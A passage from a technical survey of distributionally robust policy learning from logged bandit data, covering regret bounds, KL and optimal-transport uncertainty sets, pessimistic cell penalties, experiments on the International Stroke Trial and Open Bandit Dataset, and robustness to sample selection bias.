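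No learner can improve on this rate in general. The lower bound uses the Natarajan dimension $d_\Pi$, the largest number of contexts in which the class can make every combination of choices between two given actions. For a radius of at most 0.2, a large enough sample and a rich enough class, every learner faces some environment in which its expected regret is at least

$$\frac1{120}\sqrt{\frac{d_\Pi}{n\,\eta}}.$$

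The proof puts the patients in $d_\Pi$ contexts. In each, one action succeeds slightly more than half the time and the other slightly less, and the rates are too close to tell reliably from $n$ records which action is better. Taking the worst case shrinks the difference between them by no more than half, so choosing the wrong action still lowers the worst-case success rate. Since $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d_\Pi\log d}$ for $d$ context variables, the upper and lower bounds match in the sample size and nearly match in the complexity of the policy class. They differ in overlap, with the upper bound growing as $1/\eta$ and the lower bound as $1/\sqrt\eta$.

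Mandal points out that the lower bound describes the hardest environments, where actions are nearly tied, and that a margin condition excludes these near-ties. Faster rates may therefore be possible when most people clearly do better under one action, although Mandal's results cover only a shift in contexts.

### What the experiments compare

Wang and colleagues simulated contexts with five variables in a unit ball and three actions with normal rewards, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The logging policy took the action with the highest mean reward half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. They used their method to learn decision trees and compared the results with those of the SNIPS-based learner for the joint ball. Both learners used the same radius and propensities estimated by random forests. The scores are concept-shift values on test data, averaged over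 50 runs.

The table below shows the results with 19,500 training records. The last column gives the score of a rule that always picks the action with the highest mean and ignores shift. These scores are calculated from the formula for normal rewards, assuming that contexts are uniform over the ball.

| Radius | Concept-shift learner | Joint-ball learner | Highest-mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 | 0.248 |
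| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 | 0.182 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.090 |

Wang and colleagues say the joint-ball learner scores low because it guards against context shifts that don't occur. That can't be the main reason at small radii, where a robust rule should differ little from the highest-mean rule. Poor optimisation or noisy weights are more likely causes. The comparison also lacks an ordinary doubly robust learner, which might have matched the concept-shift learner.

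In a second test, Wang and colleagues drew new reward distributions at random from the boundary of the set at $\delta=0.1$. Over 100 test sets, the lowest mean reward was 0.217 for the concept-shift learner and 0.202 for the joint-ball learner. The difference is much smaller than in the table, perhaps because a random shift is seldom close to the worst one. For evaluation, they checked only that the estimator's error fell as the sample grew, and did not compare the estimator with another.

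They also used data from a French experiment that assigned unemployed people to intensive counselling by either a public or a private agency. The reward was 1 for finding work within six months. The concept-shift learner again had the higher estimated worst-case value. This comparison is more informative in that the benchmark is effectively a non-robust learner. With 0/1 rewards, the joint-ball learner chooses the same policy as ordinary SNIPS learning whenever its worst-case values are above zero. But a concept-shift set doesn't change the best action in any context when rewards are 0 or 1, so the gain must come from better estimation or from the restriction to trees, where the two objectives can differ.

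### When outcomes can move only a limited distance

Not every measure of concept shift penalises variable rewards as KL divergence does. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far rewards must move on average to turn one distribution into another, so the radius $\delta$ is in units of reward. If contexts are fixed and rewards have no lower limit, the worst such shift lowers the value of every deterministic policy by exactly $\delta$. The ranking of these policies doesn't change, so a learner that ignores the shift still finds the robust choice.

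For randomised policies, by contrast, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that guarding against this kind of shift is equivalent to giving the learner a bonus for abstaining. When a policy abstains on a case, for instance by referring it to an expert, the policy receives the average reward of the two actions plus a fixed bonus.

Consider one context and two actions with mean rewards $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and a policy that takes action 1 with probability $\pi$. The environment may change the two potential outcomes by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_0$, as long as $E|\Delta_1|+E|\Delta_0|\le\delta$. The policy's value falls by at most

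$$\pi\,E|\Delta_1|+(1-\pi)\,E|\Delta_0|\ \le\ \delta\max(\pi,1-\pi).$$

The worst environment reaches this limit by lowering only the reward of the more likely action. The worst-case value is therefore

$$\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0-\delta\max(\pi,1-\pi).$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$ on each side of one half, so its maximum is at $\pi=0$, $\tfrac12$ or $1$. The three candidates are worth

$$\mu_0-\delta,\qquad \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}2-\frac\delta2,\qquad \mu_1-\delta.$$

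Adding $\delta$ to all three leaves their order unchanged and turns them into $\mu_0$, $(\mu_0+\mu_1)/2+\delta/2$ and $\mu_1$. These are the rewards for choosing action 0, abstaining with a bonus of $\delta/2$, and choosing action 1.

Deciding treatment by coin toss has the best worst-case value when the two means differ by less than $\delta$. At $\delta=0.25$, treating a group A patient has a worst-case value of $0.7-0.25=0.45$, while a coin toss has $0.6-0.125=0.475$. In group B, where treatment lowers the recovery rate by 0.3, never treating is still better, with a worst-case value of 0.25 compared with 0.225 for a coin toss. If nothing changes, the coin toss lowers group A's recovery rate from 0.7 to 0.6.

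Randomising helps because the environment has to divide a single allowance between the two actions before the coin is tossed. If each action's reward could fall by $\delta$ independently, the coin toss would also lose $\delta$, so it would give no protection. Randomising would therefore protect poorly against an illness that becomes more severe whatever the doctor does. Unlike the gain from randomising under a KL ball, the gain here depends only on the two mean rewards, so the clinic can estimate it without knowing whether the same patients respond to both treatments.

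The equivalence also requires a separate limit in each context, as in Wang and colleagues' definition. Sawarni and colleagues state it for a limit on the whole distribution, but their proof takes the worst case in each context separately. If only the average shift were limited, all of it could occur in contexts where the policy is deterministic. The worst-case loss for a policy that randomised in only some contexts would then be the full $\delta$, provided that rewards had enough room to fall.

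When the shift is limited in each context, letting the policy toss a coin also makes learning faster. Sawarni and colleagues find a set of near-optimal policies and abstain only where these policies disagree. With known propensities, their bound implies that the learned policy's worst-case value falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most order $1/(\delta n)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The near-ties behind the $n^{-1/2}$ lower bound don't slow learning here, because the learner doesn't have to find the better action in those contexts. With unknown propensities, a doubly robust version has the same rate if the product of the propensity and outcome errors is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Their simulations tested abstention and safe improvement over an existing policy, but not under a shift in outcomes.

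## Separate limits on context shift and outcome shift

A clinic that opens a branch may expect a different mix of patients and somewhat different responses to treatment. A joint ball allows for both, but its single radius limits only the total shift, so in its worst environment nearly all of the shift may be in outcomes. Two-layer sets, or factored sets, have one radius for contexts, $\delta_x$, and another for outcomes, $\delta_y$.

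### The worst rewards, then the worst mix

A cell is a combination of a context and an action, such as treated patients in group B. The worst reward in a cell is the lowest mean among the outcome distributions within $\delta_y$ of the training one:

$$q(x,a)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal U_y(x,a)}E_Q[Y].$$

The two-layer value of a policy takes these worst rewards and finds the worst mix of contexts within $\delta_x$:

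$$V_{\delta_x,\delta_y}(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U_x}E_P\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,q(X,a)\Big].$$

The analyst can solve the two problems in turn because each cell has its own limit on outcome shift. Lowering the reward in one cell doesn't change how far it can fall in another, so the worst-case outcomes are the same for every mix of contexts and every policy. The analyst needs to calculate them only once.

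With KL divergence and $\delta_y=0.1$, the clinic's recovery rates fall from 0.7 to 0.485 for treated A patients, from 0.2 to 0.046 for treated B patients and from 0.5 to 0.280 for untreated patients. A context radius of 0.223 then lets group B grow to half of all patients, as at the branch. The radius of the joint ball in the table is the sum of these two radii, which by the KL chain rule is large enough for the ball to contain each policy's worst two-layer environment.

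| Policy | Original clinic | Joint ball, $\delta=0.323$ | Two layers, $\delta_x=0.223$, $\delta_y=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only group A | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The joint ball leaves the policies in their original order, as it always does when rewards are 0 or 1. The two-layer value is slightly higher for treating no one than for treating everyone, which is the correct order at the branch.

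### Two KL radii

*Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) introduced this value with a KL ball in each layer. It can be computed using two duals from the one-shift sets. The single-context dual for concept shift gives $q(x,a)$, with $\alpha$ optimized separately in each cell. The dual for the context ball then gives the policy's value, with $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)$ in place of the mean reward $m_\pi(x)$.

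The learner estimates $q$ in each cell from that cell's records. It then alternates between finding the best context-level $\alpha$ for the current policy and improving the policy by gradient ascent. The problem is generally not concave in the policy, so Mu and colleagues suggest trying several starting points.

Their printed formula for $q$ divides each cell's sum of $e^{-Y/\alpha}$ by the expected number of records. This brings back the problem with unnormalised weights, which dividing by the actual number solves. If a cell has fewer than $e^{-\delta_y}$ times its expected records, the estimate is infinite. With 1,000 records from the clinic and $\delta_y=0.1$, this happens for treated B patients about 29% of the time.

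The theory assumes a finite number of contexts, each with at least some fixed probability, and a known context distribution. Every cell then fills up as records accumulate. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $M$ cells, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, of order

$$\frac{32\,e^{1/\underline\alpha}}{\delta_y^2\,\underline\alpha^2\,p}\sqrt{\frac{\log n\,\log(2M/\varepsilon)}{n}},$$

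where $p$ is the probability of the rarest cell and $\underline\alpha$ is the smallest best $\alpha$ in any cell. The same rate holds for learning. At the clinic, with $\delta_y=0.1$, the fraction in front is about 1.1 million. It also grows without limit as $\delta_y$ approaches zero, although the problem then becomes ordinary estimation within each cell.

Continuous contexts need another method, because no two records share a cell. Mu and colleagues fit models $F_j(x,a)$ of the mean of $(-Y)^j$ for $j=1,\dots,5$ and put them into a Taylor series for the expectation in the cell's dual:

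$$E\big[e^{-Y/\alpha}\mid x,a\big]\approx1+\sum_{j=1}^5\frac{F_j(x,a)}{j!\,\alpha^j}.$$

They preferred this to regressing $e^{-Y/\alpha}$ on the context for many values of $\alpha$, which was unstable when $\alpha$ was small. But the series also fails for small $\alpha$. For a success rate of 0.2 and $\alpha=0.2$, the true expectation is 0.80, but the series gives −1.67, whose logarithm is undefined. The method therefore suits small outcome radii, for which the best $\alpha$ is large. It also has no doubly robust correction, so errors in the five models directly affect the result.

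Mu and colleagues tested this version with policies based on linear scores, which are too simple to pick the best action in every context. They used a simulation with four groups of cases, an image-classification dataset in which two groups made up 70% and 30% of the training data but 15% and 85% of the test data, and the Michigan voting experiment. For the voting data, they trained on one city and tested on others with very different voters. The two-layer learner beat ordinary importance weighting, POEM and the joint-ball learner in all three tests. In the simulation, it used a fixed $\delta_x$, while POEM and the joint-ball learner used the setting that worked best for each test population. The two-layer learner did worse than ordinary learning when the test population closely resembled the training one.

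These results mainly support the context layer. The main experiments used $\delta_y=0.001$, which lowers a success rate of 0.5 by only about 0.02, and no competing method allowed the contexts alone to shift. In a separate test where only the outcomes shifted, both the two-layer and joint-ball learners did well.

### Moving probability instead of reweighting it

A KL ball in either layer still excludes anything that had zero probability in training, whereas a set based on optimal transport can include it. The analyst chooses a cost $c(z,z')$ for moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. The transport cost between $P_0$ and $P$ is that of the cheapest plan for turning one into the other:

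$$T(P_0,P)=\min_{\gamma}E_\gamma[c(Z,Z')],$$

where the plan $\gamma$ is a joint distribution that pairs $Z$ from $P_0$ with $Z'$ from $P$. When $c$ is the ordinary distance, $T$ is the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose half of the recorded patients given a treatment recovered fully, with a reward of 1, and the other half recovered partially, with a reward of 0.5, so none failed to recover.

| Uncertainty set | Worst distribution | Mean reward |
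|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.1 | 28% full, 72% partial | 0.64 |
| KL, radius 0.69 or more | All partial | 0.50 |
| Transport at cost $\lvert y-y'\rvert$, radius 0.1 | For example, 50% full, 30% partial, 20% none | 0.65 |
| Transport at cost $\lvert y-y'\rvert$, radius 0.5 | For example, 25% full, 75% none | 0.25 |
| Transport at cost $(y-y')^2$, radius 0.01 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.4 | 0.65 |

No KL radius allows a mean below 0.5, but a transport radius can, because it can include failures. The transport cost function determines which changes fit within that radius. With squared cost, many small deteriorations use less of the radius than a few large ones with the same effect on the mean.

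The dual again replaces the limit with a price $\alpha$, this time per unit of transport:

$$q(x,a)=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{E\Big[\min_{y'}\big\{y'+\alpha\,c(Y,y')\big\}\,\Big|\,x,a\Big]-\alpha\delta_y\Big\}.$$

For each recorded reward $Y$, the inner minimum selects the replacement $y'$ with the lowest sum of reward and transport penalty. Suppose the transport distance is $|y-y'|$ and rewards can't fall below zero. If $\alpha<1$, the best replacement is 0, with a penalty of $\alpha Y$. If $\alpha\ge1$, no replacement lowers the sum, so the reward stays at $Y$. The expression to maximise is therefore $\alpha(\mu-\delta_y)$ up to $\alpha=1$ and $\mu-\alpha\delta_y$ beyond it, which gives $q=\max(\mu-\delta_y,0)$.

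The context layer has the same form. With $m(x)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)q(x,a)$,

$$V_{\delta_x,\delta_y}(\pi)=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{E_{P_0}\Big[\min_{x'}\big\{m(x')+\alpha\,c(X,x')\big\}\Big]-\alpha\delta_x\Big\}.$$

These radii are easier to interpret than KL radii. If the transport cost from group A to group B is 1, then $\delta_x=0.3$ means that group B's share can rise by up to 30 percentage points, just enough to include the branch. With the cost $|y-y'|$, $\delta_y=0.1$ means that recovery rates can fall by up to 10 points. Under both limits, the worst-case value is 0.35 for treating everyone and 0.40 for treating no one.

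Adjaho and Christensen illustrate the difference for contexts with a program that pays families to keep children in school. In the experiment, 10% of households live one mile from the school, 80% two miles and 10% ten miles. One target population has 80% of households at one mile and 10% at each of the other distances, and a second has 80% at ten miles and 10% at each of the others. Both have the same KL divergence from the experiment, about 1.46. Their transport distances differ. The first is 0.7, because 70% of households must be moved by one mile, and the second is 5.6, because 70% must be moved by eight miles.

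Being able to include new values is more useful for outcomes than for contexts. An analyst knows what a reward of zero is worth even if nobody in the records received it. But the records contain no information about how people in a new context would respond. The inner minimum over $x'$ needs a value of $m$ for every context, so the analyst has to get the values for new contexts from a model that extrapolates.

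### What each method allows to shift

Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, uses transport only for the outcomes. In the main version, the analyst knows the target contexts, and the outcome distribution in each context can shift by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\delta_y$. As in the outcome-only set of Adjaho and Christensen, robustness doesn't change the ranking of deterministic policies if outcomes have no lower limit. A lower limit can change the ranking, because the outcomes of a treatment that rarely works are already close to the limit and can't get much worse. An extension also allows an unknown shift in the contexts, but only by reweighting contexts that occur in training. In data from welfare-to-work experiments of the early 1980s, Kido's robust rule produced better outcomes in the target population than a rule that assumed unchanged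 responses.

Adjaho and Christensen instead put one transport ball around the joint distribution of the context and both potential outcomes. The transport cost is the distance between the contexts plus the change in each outcome. When a person's context changes in this ball, they keep their own outcomes, whereas in a two-layer set, probability that moves to a new context takes on the responses of that context. For example, if a rule treats patients under 60, the worst environment turns some 59-year-olds who need the treatment into 60-year-olds who don't get it.

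Robust policies for this set therefore keep people with large average treatment effects away from the boundary between treatment and no treatment. Unlike Kido's, the worst-case value here also depends on how much treatment effects vary among people with the same context, which the data alone do not determine. Adjaho and Christensen derive upper and lower bounds on this value, and estimators that need further assumptions.

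*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos) uses a separate transport ball for each layer, with squared distance as the transport cost. Its error bound doesn't depend on either radius and has far smaller constants than the bounds for KL sets. At the clinic, the bound is about $38/\sqrt n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.38 with 10,000 records. The theorem requires a finite set of contexts that all have positive probability in training, so it covers a context missing from the sample only if that context occurs in the training population.

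Finding the inner minimum over all contexts also takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation and estimate the gradient from a random sample of contexts, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of contexts.

They tested the method on the International Stroke Trial, which randomised 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin. To create a shift, they removed from the training data half of the patients who were not fully conscious. The outcome was a cost based on events within 14 days, so the worst case is an upper bound. A policy that chose at random between giving both drugs and giving neither had an average cost of 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. The smoothed transport method gave upper bounds of 0.59, 0.76 and 1.05 at radii of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Two-layer KL sets gave 0.30, 0.374 and 0.74 at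 radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The bounds at the two smaller KL radii fell below the test cost, one only narrowly, while all the transport bounds were valid but loose. Since the radii are on different scales, the test doesn't show which kind of set is better.

### Pessimism about cells with few records

The overestimated rewards that mislead a learner often belong to actions with few records. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, counter this by subtracting a penalty for sampling error from each cell. This is pessimism about the data, separate from the caution about a changed environment. Their method allows any bounded transport cost, including one that reflects how serious a change in a patient's condition is. For rewards between 0 and 1, it has three steps:

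1. In each cell, use the dual formula to estimate the worst reward $\hat q(x,a)$ from the cell's $N$ records.
2. Subtract the penalty
$$\beta(N)=\min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\varepsilon)}{2N}}\Big\},$$
where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, and replace negative results with zero. An empty cell also gets zero.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case value over mixes of contexts, using these reduced rewards.

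With 1,000 records from the clinic and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the penalty is 0.14 for the cell with 400 treated A patients and 0.45 for the cell with 40 treated B patients.

Unlike the bound of Shen and colleagues, the penalty doesn't depend on how many values the reward can take. The improvement comes from the function inside the dual, $\min_{y'}\{y'+\alpha c(y,y')\}$, which never decreases at any $y$ as $\alpha$ increases. For any threshold, the sets of rewards where the function exceeds that threshold are therefore nested as $\alpha$ changes. A standard inequality for the error of an empirical distribution function covers all the nested sets together, so the proof needs no grid of $\alpha$ values and works for continuous rewards.

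### Which cells the data must cover

With high probability the reduced rewards give a lower bound $\underline V(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for every policy at once, after a further deduction for error in the context distribution. That deduction is the same for all policies, so the learner never has to calculate it. Let $\pi^*$ be the best robust policy. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound, so

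$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline V(\pi^*),$$

and the regret is at most $V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\pi^*)$. This gap contains penalties only for the actions that $\pi^*$ takes. If some other action has few records, its low score just makes the learner less likely to choose it.

The contexts are different because the environment, not the policy, determines them. Any context set with a positive radius contains mixes that give every possible context some probability, since moving a small enough amount of probability anywhere is affordable. The training population must therefore include every context. Luong and colleagues combine both requirements in a coverage coefficient. For a deterministic $\pi^*$, it is

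$$C=\max_{P\in\mathcal U_x}\sum_x\frac{P(x)}{\sqrt{P_0(x)\,\pi_0(\pi^*(x)\mid x)}}.$$

The denominator is the square root of the probability that a logged record has context $x$ and the best policy's action. The maximum occurs at the mix that puts the most weight on poorly covered cells. At the clinic, $\pi^*$ treats only group A, so the relevant cells are treated A patients, with probability 0.4, and untreated B patients, with probability 0.16. Without a context shift, $C=1.76$. If group B can grow to half of all patients, $C=2.04$.

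With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the regret is at most

$$7.52\,C\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4M/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

This is about $37/\sqrt n$ at the clinic, almost the same as the bound of Shen and colleagues. If the doctors had treated only one B patient in 1,000, their bound would rise to about $485/\sqrt n$ because it depends on the rarest cell. The new bound would fall slightly, to $34/\sqrt n$, so avoiding a harmful treatment no longer makes the guarantee worse.

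Luong and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general. Their proof uses problems with one safe context, where the reward is guaranteed, and several difficult contexts, each with a default action and some rarely logged alternatives. One alternative in one difficult context is slightly better than the default, and all the others are slightly worse. The learner has to find it from a few records, while the worst mix moves probability from the safe context to a difficult one. For large enough samples, the regret in some such problem exceeds a constant times $C\sqrt{\log(4M/\varepsilon)/n}$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor of about 1,500.

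Neither bound requires known propensities or accurate nuisance models, because the learner only counts and averages within cells. However, the set of contexts must be finite. Ten yes/no variables and two actions make 2,048 cells. If all are equally likely, $C$ is at least 45, and the regret bound is below 1 only with about 1.4 million records. The doubly robust methods avoid this by using regressions to share information between similar contexts.

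In simulations with at least four million records, the average regret was about $0.38\,C/\sqrt n$, roughly a fiftieth of the bound. With about 1,000 records, the learner nearly always chose an action that had many records but no reward, because every useful action had too few records to overcome its penalty. In a test on 58 reward distributions, the penalty was at least 2.8 times the 95th percentile of the actual errors. A user may therefore want to scale the penalty down, but would then lose the guarantee.

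### The stroke trial, split by country

Luong and colleagues also used the International Stroke Trial, but with a shift that was already in the data. They trained on most of the trial's countries and tested on 2,002 patients from Australia, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands. The reward was 1 for a patient who was alive and independent after six months. There were six combinations of aspirin and heparin doses and four contexts, defined by age (under 70 or not) and consciousness.

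The context radius matters only for a restricted policy class. The experimenters therefore limited heparin to an average of 30% across the four contexts, so that giving it to one group left less for the others. They chose the radii based on performance in training countries held out for validation. The main baseline is the same pessimistic learner with both radii set to zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the uncertainty sets.

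With each country weighted equally, the robust policy scored 43.36% and the zero-radii policy scored 36.30%. The 90% interval for the gap between them was 1.24 to 11.45 percentage points. The joint-ball learner scored 35.84%. These are doubly robust estimates based on the trial's randomisation.

| Test country | Patients | Share of patients in a different context from training | Robust policy (%) | Zero radii (%) |
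|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 594 | 0.031 | 37.57 | 32.04 |
| Austria | 229 | 0.072 | 43.18 | 25.25 |
| Czechia | 466 | 0.187 | 44.12 | 41.25 |
| Netherlands | 713 | 0.076 | 48.58 | 46.65 |

This is a real shift and a fair comparison, and the robust policy did better in every country. But Austria, with the fewest patients, accounts for almost two thirds of the average gap. The mix of patients differed most in Czechia, yet the gain there was small, which is not what we would expect from protection against context shift. The interval comes from resampling hospitals within the four countries, so it leaves out the variation from choosing other countries or training the policies on other patients.

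The seven-point gap is also hard to believe. In the original 1997 trial report, aspirin changed this outcome by little more than one percentage point on average, and heparin didn't change it. Two ways of allocating the same drugs could differ by seven points only if the drugs' effects varied greatly between groups of patients.

Another doubt is that the gain may come as much from an interaction between the radii as from protection against a shift. With the cost $|y-y'|$, the outcome radius subtracts the same amount from every cell, which can't change the ranking of policies unless some rewards reach the floor of zero. The sampling penalties were between 0.07 and 0.26, large enough to push cells with poor outcomes to that floor. In validation, neither radius changed the score when the other was zero. The score changed only when the largest context radius was combined with one of the two largest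 outcome radii, and the experimenters selected the largest of both.

### Clicks without a built-in shift

The other real-data test used the Open Bandit Dataset, a log of recommendations on the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The site had shown items at random in three campaigns, with 450,000 to 1.4 million records each. Luong and colleagues randomly split the records into training, validation and test sets. The table gives each learned policy's estimated click rate on the test records.

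| Learner | Men's items | Women's items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.544% | 0.483% | 0.327% |
| Joint KL ball | 0.614% | 0.936% | 0.837% |
| Classifier with inverse propensity weights | 1.087% | 1.410% | 1.436% |
| POEM | 1.570% | 1.315% | 1.086% |
| Shen and colleagues | 2.129% | 1.763% | 1.734% |
| Luong and colleagues | 2.155% | 1.796% | 1.817% |

The data are split by record, so the training and test sets come from the same distribution. The results can therefore show how well each method learns from sparse data, but not whether it withstands a shift. The robust parts of the two best learners also have almost no effect here. The context radius doesn't affect an unrestricted policy, and with 0/1 rewards and squared cost, a cell with click rate $\theta$ has a worst-case reward of $\theta-\sqrt{\delta_y\theta}$ or zero, whichever is larger. This rises with $\theta$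 wherever it is positive, so the learner of Shen and colleagues essentially picks the item with the highest observed click rate in each context, and comparing the last two rows mainly tests the effect of pessimism.

Even that comparison is inconclusive. A policy that picks one of 34 items matches about 2,700 of the test records for men's items, so the lead of 0.026 points amounts to less than one click. The leads in the other two campaigns amount to about one click and three clicks. Luong and colleagues say the table doesn't establish a statistically significant ranking. They also scaled the penalty down to between a tenth and a quarter of its theoretical size, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

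The joint-ball learner's low scores are weak evidence about KL sets in general. The learner produced the same decision tree at every radius, as the result for 0/1 rewards predicts, and its estimates rest on only 16 to 34 clicks per campaign.

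## Training data selected by an unknown process

Clinical trials seldom enrol a random sample of the people who will later receive the treatment. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) attributes this to experimenters choosing sites that are nearby or where they already know people, looking for patients who are likely to respond, and leaving out groups that need special protection. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) points out that randomising the treatment doesn't remove this bias, because some process has already selected who enters the trial.

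The uncertainty sets described so far limit how much the new environment differs from the old one, regardless of why they differ. *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias* (Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel, 2021) attributes the difference to selection into the training data. Every member of the target population has a selection variable $S$, which is 1 if the person entered the training data and 0 otherwise. The analyst sees only the records with $S=1$ and knows nothing about the other people, not even their contexts. This is harder than the missing-outcome problem studied in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026), where everyone's context and treatment are recorded, so the analyst can estimate which kinds of people tend to have missing outcomes.

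### From selection probabilities to density ratios

Let $P$ be the distribution in the target population and $s=P(S=1)$ the share of that population in the training data. The training environment is $P_0=P(\cdot\mid S=1)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P_0(x,a,y)=\frac{P(S=1\mid x,a,y)}{s}\,P(x,a,y).$$

The density ratio is therefore

$$L(x,a,y)=\frac{P(x,a,y)}{P_0(x,a,y)}=\frac{s}{P(S=1\mid x,a,y)}.$$

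Suppose the clinic serves a town where half of the patients are in group A and half are in group B. The clinic sees 80% of the patients in group A and 20% of those in group B. It therefore treats half of the town's patients, and 80% of the patients it treats are in group A, as before. The density ratio is $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for group A and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for group B.

The analyst can't estimate these ratios without data on the people who stayed away. Hatt and colleagues instead assume a limit $\Gamma\ge1$ on how far the odds of selection can be from their population average:

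$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-P(S=1\mid x,a,y)}{P(S=1\mid x,a,y)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

By Bayes' rule again, the middle expression is the ratio of $P(x,a,y\mid S=0)$ to $P(x,a,y\mid S=1)$. So $\Gamma$ limits how much the people left out can differ from the people in the data. At $\Gamma=4$, every combination of $x$, $a$ and $y$ is at least a quarter and at most four times as common among the people left out as among the people in the data.

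The target population is a mixture of these two parts, so $L$ equals $s$ plus $1-s$ times that ratio. It must lie between

$$l=s+\frac{1-s}{\Gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=s+(1-s)\,\Gamma.$$

In the town, $s=0.5$ and $\Gamma=4$ give $l=0.625$ and $u=2.5$. Both limits are close to 1 if the data cover almost the whole population, and close to $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ if the data cover a tiny part of it.

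### Is this different from a divergence ball?

Hatt and colleagues call their approach "fundamentally different" from distributionally robust optimisation. They say the latter allows arbitrary changes in the distribution, whereas their training data come from the target population.

The restriction rules out little, because a selection process can explain almost any shift in contexts, outcomes or both. For example, if no kind of case is less than a tenth as common in an environment as in training, we can set $s$ to 0.1 and select each case from that environment with probability $s/L$. The selected cases then have exactly the training distribution. Much as a radius limits a ball, only the choice of $\Gamma$ and $s$ limits the set.

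*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) makes the connection exact for a closely related model. Limits of $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ on the density ratio define a ball for an "improper" $f$-divergence, where $f$ is zero between the limits and infinite outside them. The same construction works with $l$ and $u$ as the limits. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) proves a similar result for an odds bound on hidden confounding.

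The selection model adds the information that the training cases make up a share $s$ of the target population, so every kind of case in the data must also occur in that population. If an advertisement has a click rate of 0.5% in the training data, even a small KL ball allows for no clicks at all, but the selection model with $s=0.5$ and $\Gamma=4$ guarantees a rate of at least $0.625\times0.5\%\approx0.31\%$ in the target population.

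But like a KL ball, the set excludes any population that includes types of people who never appear in training. A trial's eligibility rules give such people a selection probability of zero, which no finite $\Gamma$ allows. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a worst case gives false comfort if it leaves out the shift that happens.

### Finding the worst case by sorting

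For each record, Hatt and colleagues calculate a score $\psi_i(\pi)$, which is the record's contribution to the direct, inverse propensity or doubly robust estimate of the policy's value. They then look for the weights $R_i$ between $l$ and $u$ that make the weighted average score as low as possible. (They treat outcomes as costs and look for the highest average, so the signs here are reversed.)

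The worst weights give $u$ to the lowest scores and $l$ to the rest. With the scores in increasing order, the worst-case value is

$$\hat V_\Gamma(\pi)=\min_{0\le k\le n}\frac{u\sum_{i\le k}\psi_{(i)}+l\sum_{i>k}\psi_{(i)}}{uk+l(n-k)}.$$

The algorithm starts with every weight at $l$. It then raises the weights to $u$ one at a time, starting with the lowest score, as long as the next score is below the current weighted average. With $l=0.625$, $u=2.5$ and scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average starts at 0.5. Raising the first weight lowers the average to 0.35, and raising the second lowers it to about 0.336. The algorithm then stops because the next score, 0.6, is above the average.

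| Number of scores with weight 2.5 | Weighted average | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 1.750 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 2.125 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 2.500 |

After two steps the average is 0.336. The next score, 0.6, is higher, so the search stops.

However, no population can match this answer. A density ratio must have mean 1 in the training data, but the mean weight here is 1.375. Dividing by the total rescales the weights, so each of the three highest scores gets a weight of $0.625/1.375\approx0.45$. This is below $l$ and implies a selection probability of $0.5/0.45\approx1.1$, above the maximum of 1. Hatt and colleagues use the mean of 1 to justify the division but don't impose it on the weights. Their worst case can therefore be lower than the selection model allows, and it depends only on the ratio $u/l$.

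With the constraint, the worst case has a simple form. Write $L=l+(1-l)M$, where $M$ is non-negative and has mean 1. Since $L$ is at most $u$, $M$ is at most

$$\frac{u-l}{1-l}=\frac{(1-s)(\Gamma-1/\Gamma)}{(1-s)(1-1/\Gamma)}=\Gamma+1.$$

The lowest possible mean of $M\psi$ is then the CVaR, here the mean over the worst $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of scores, and the worst-case value is

$$l\,E_{P_0}[\psi]+(1-l)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}(\psi).$$

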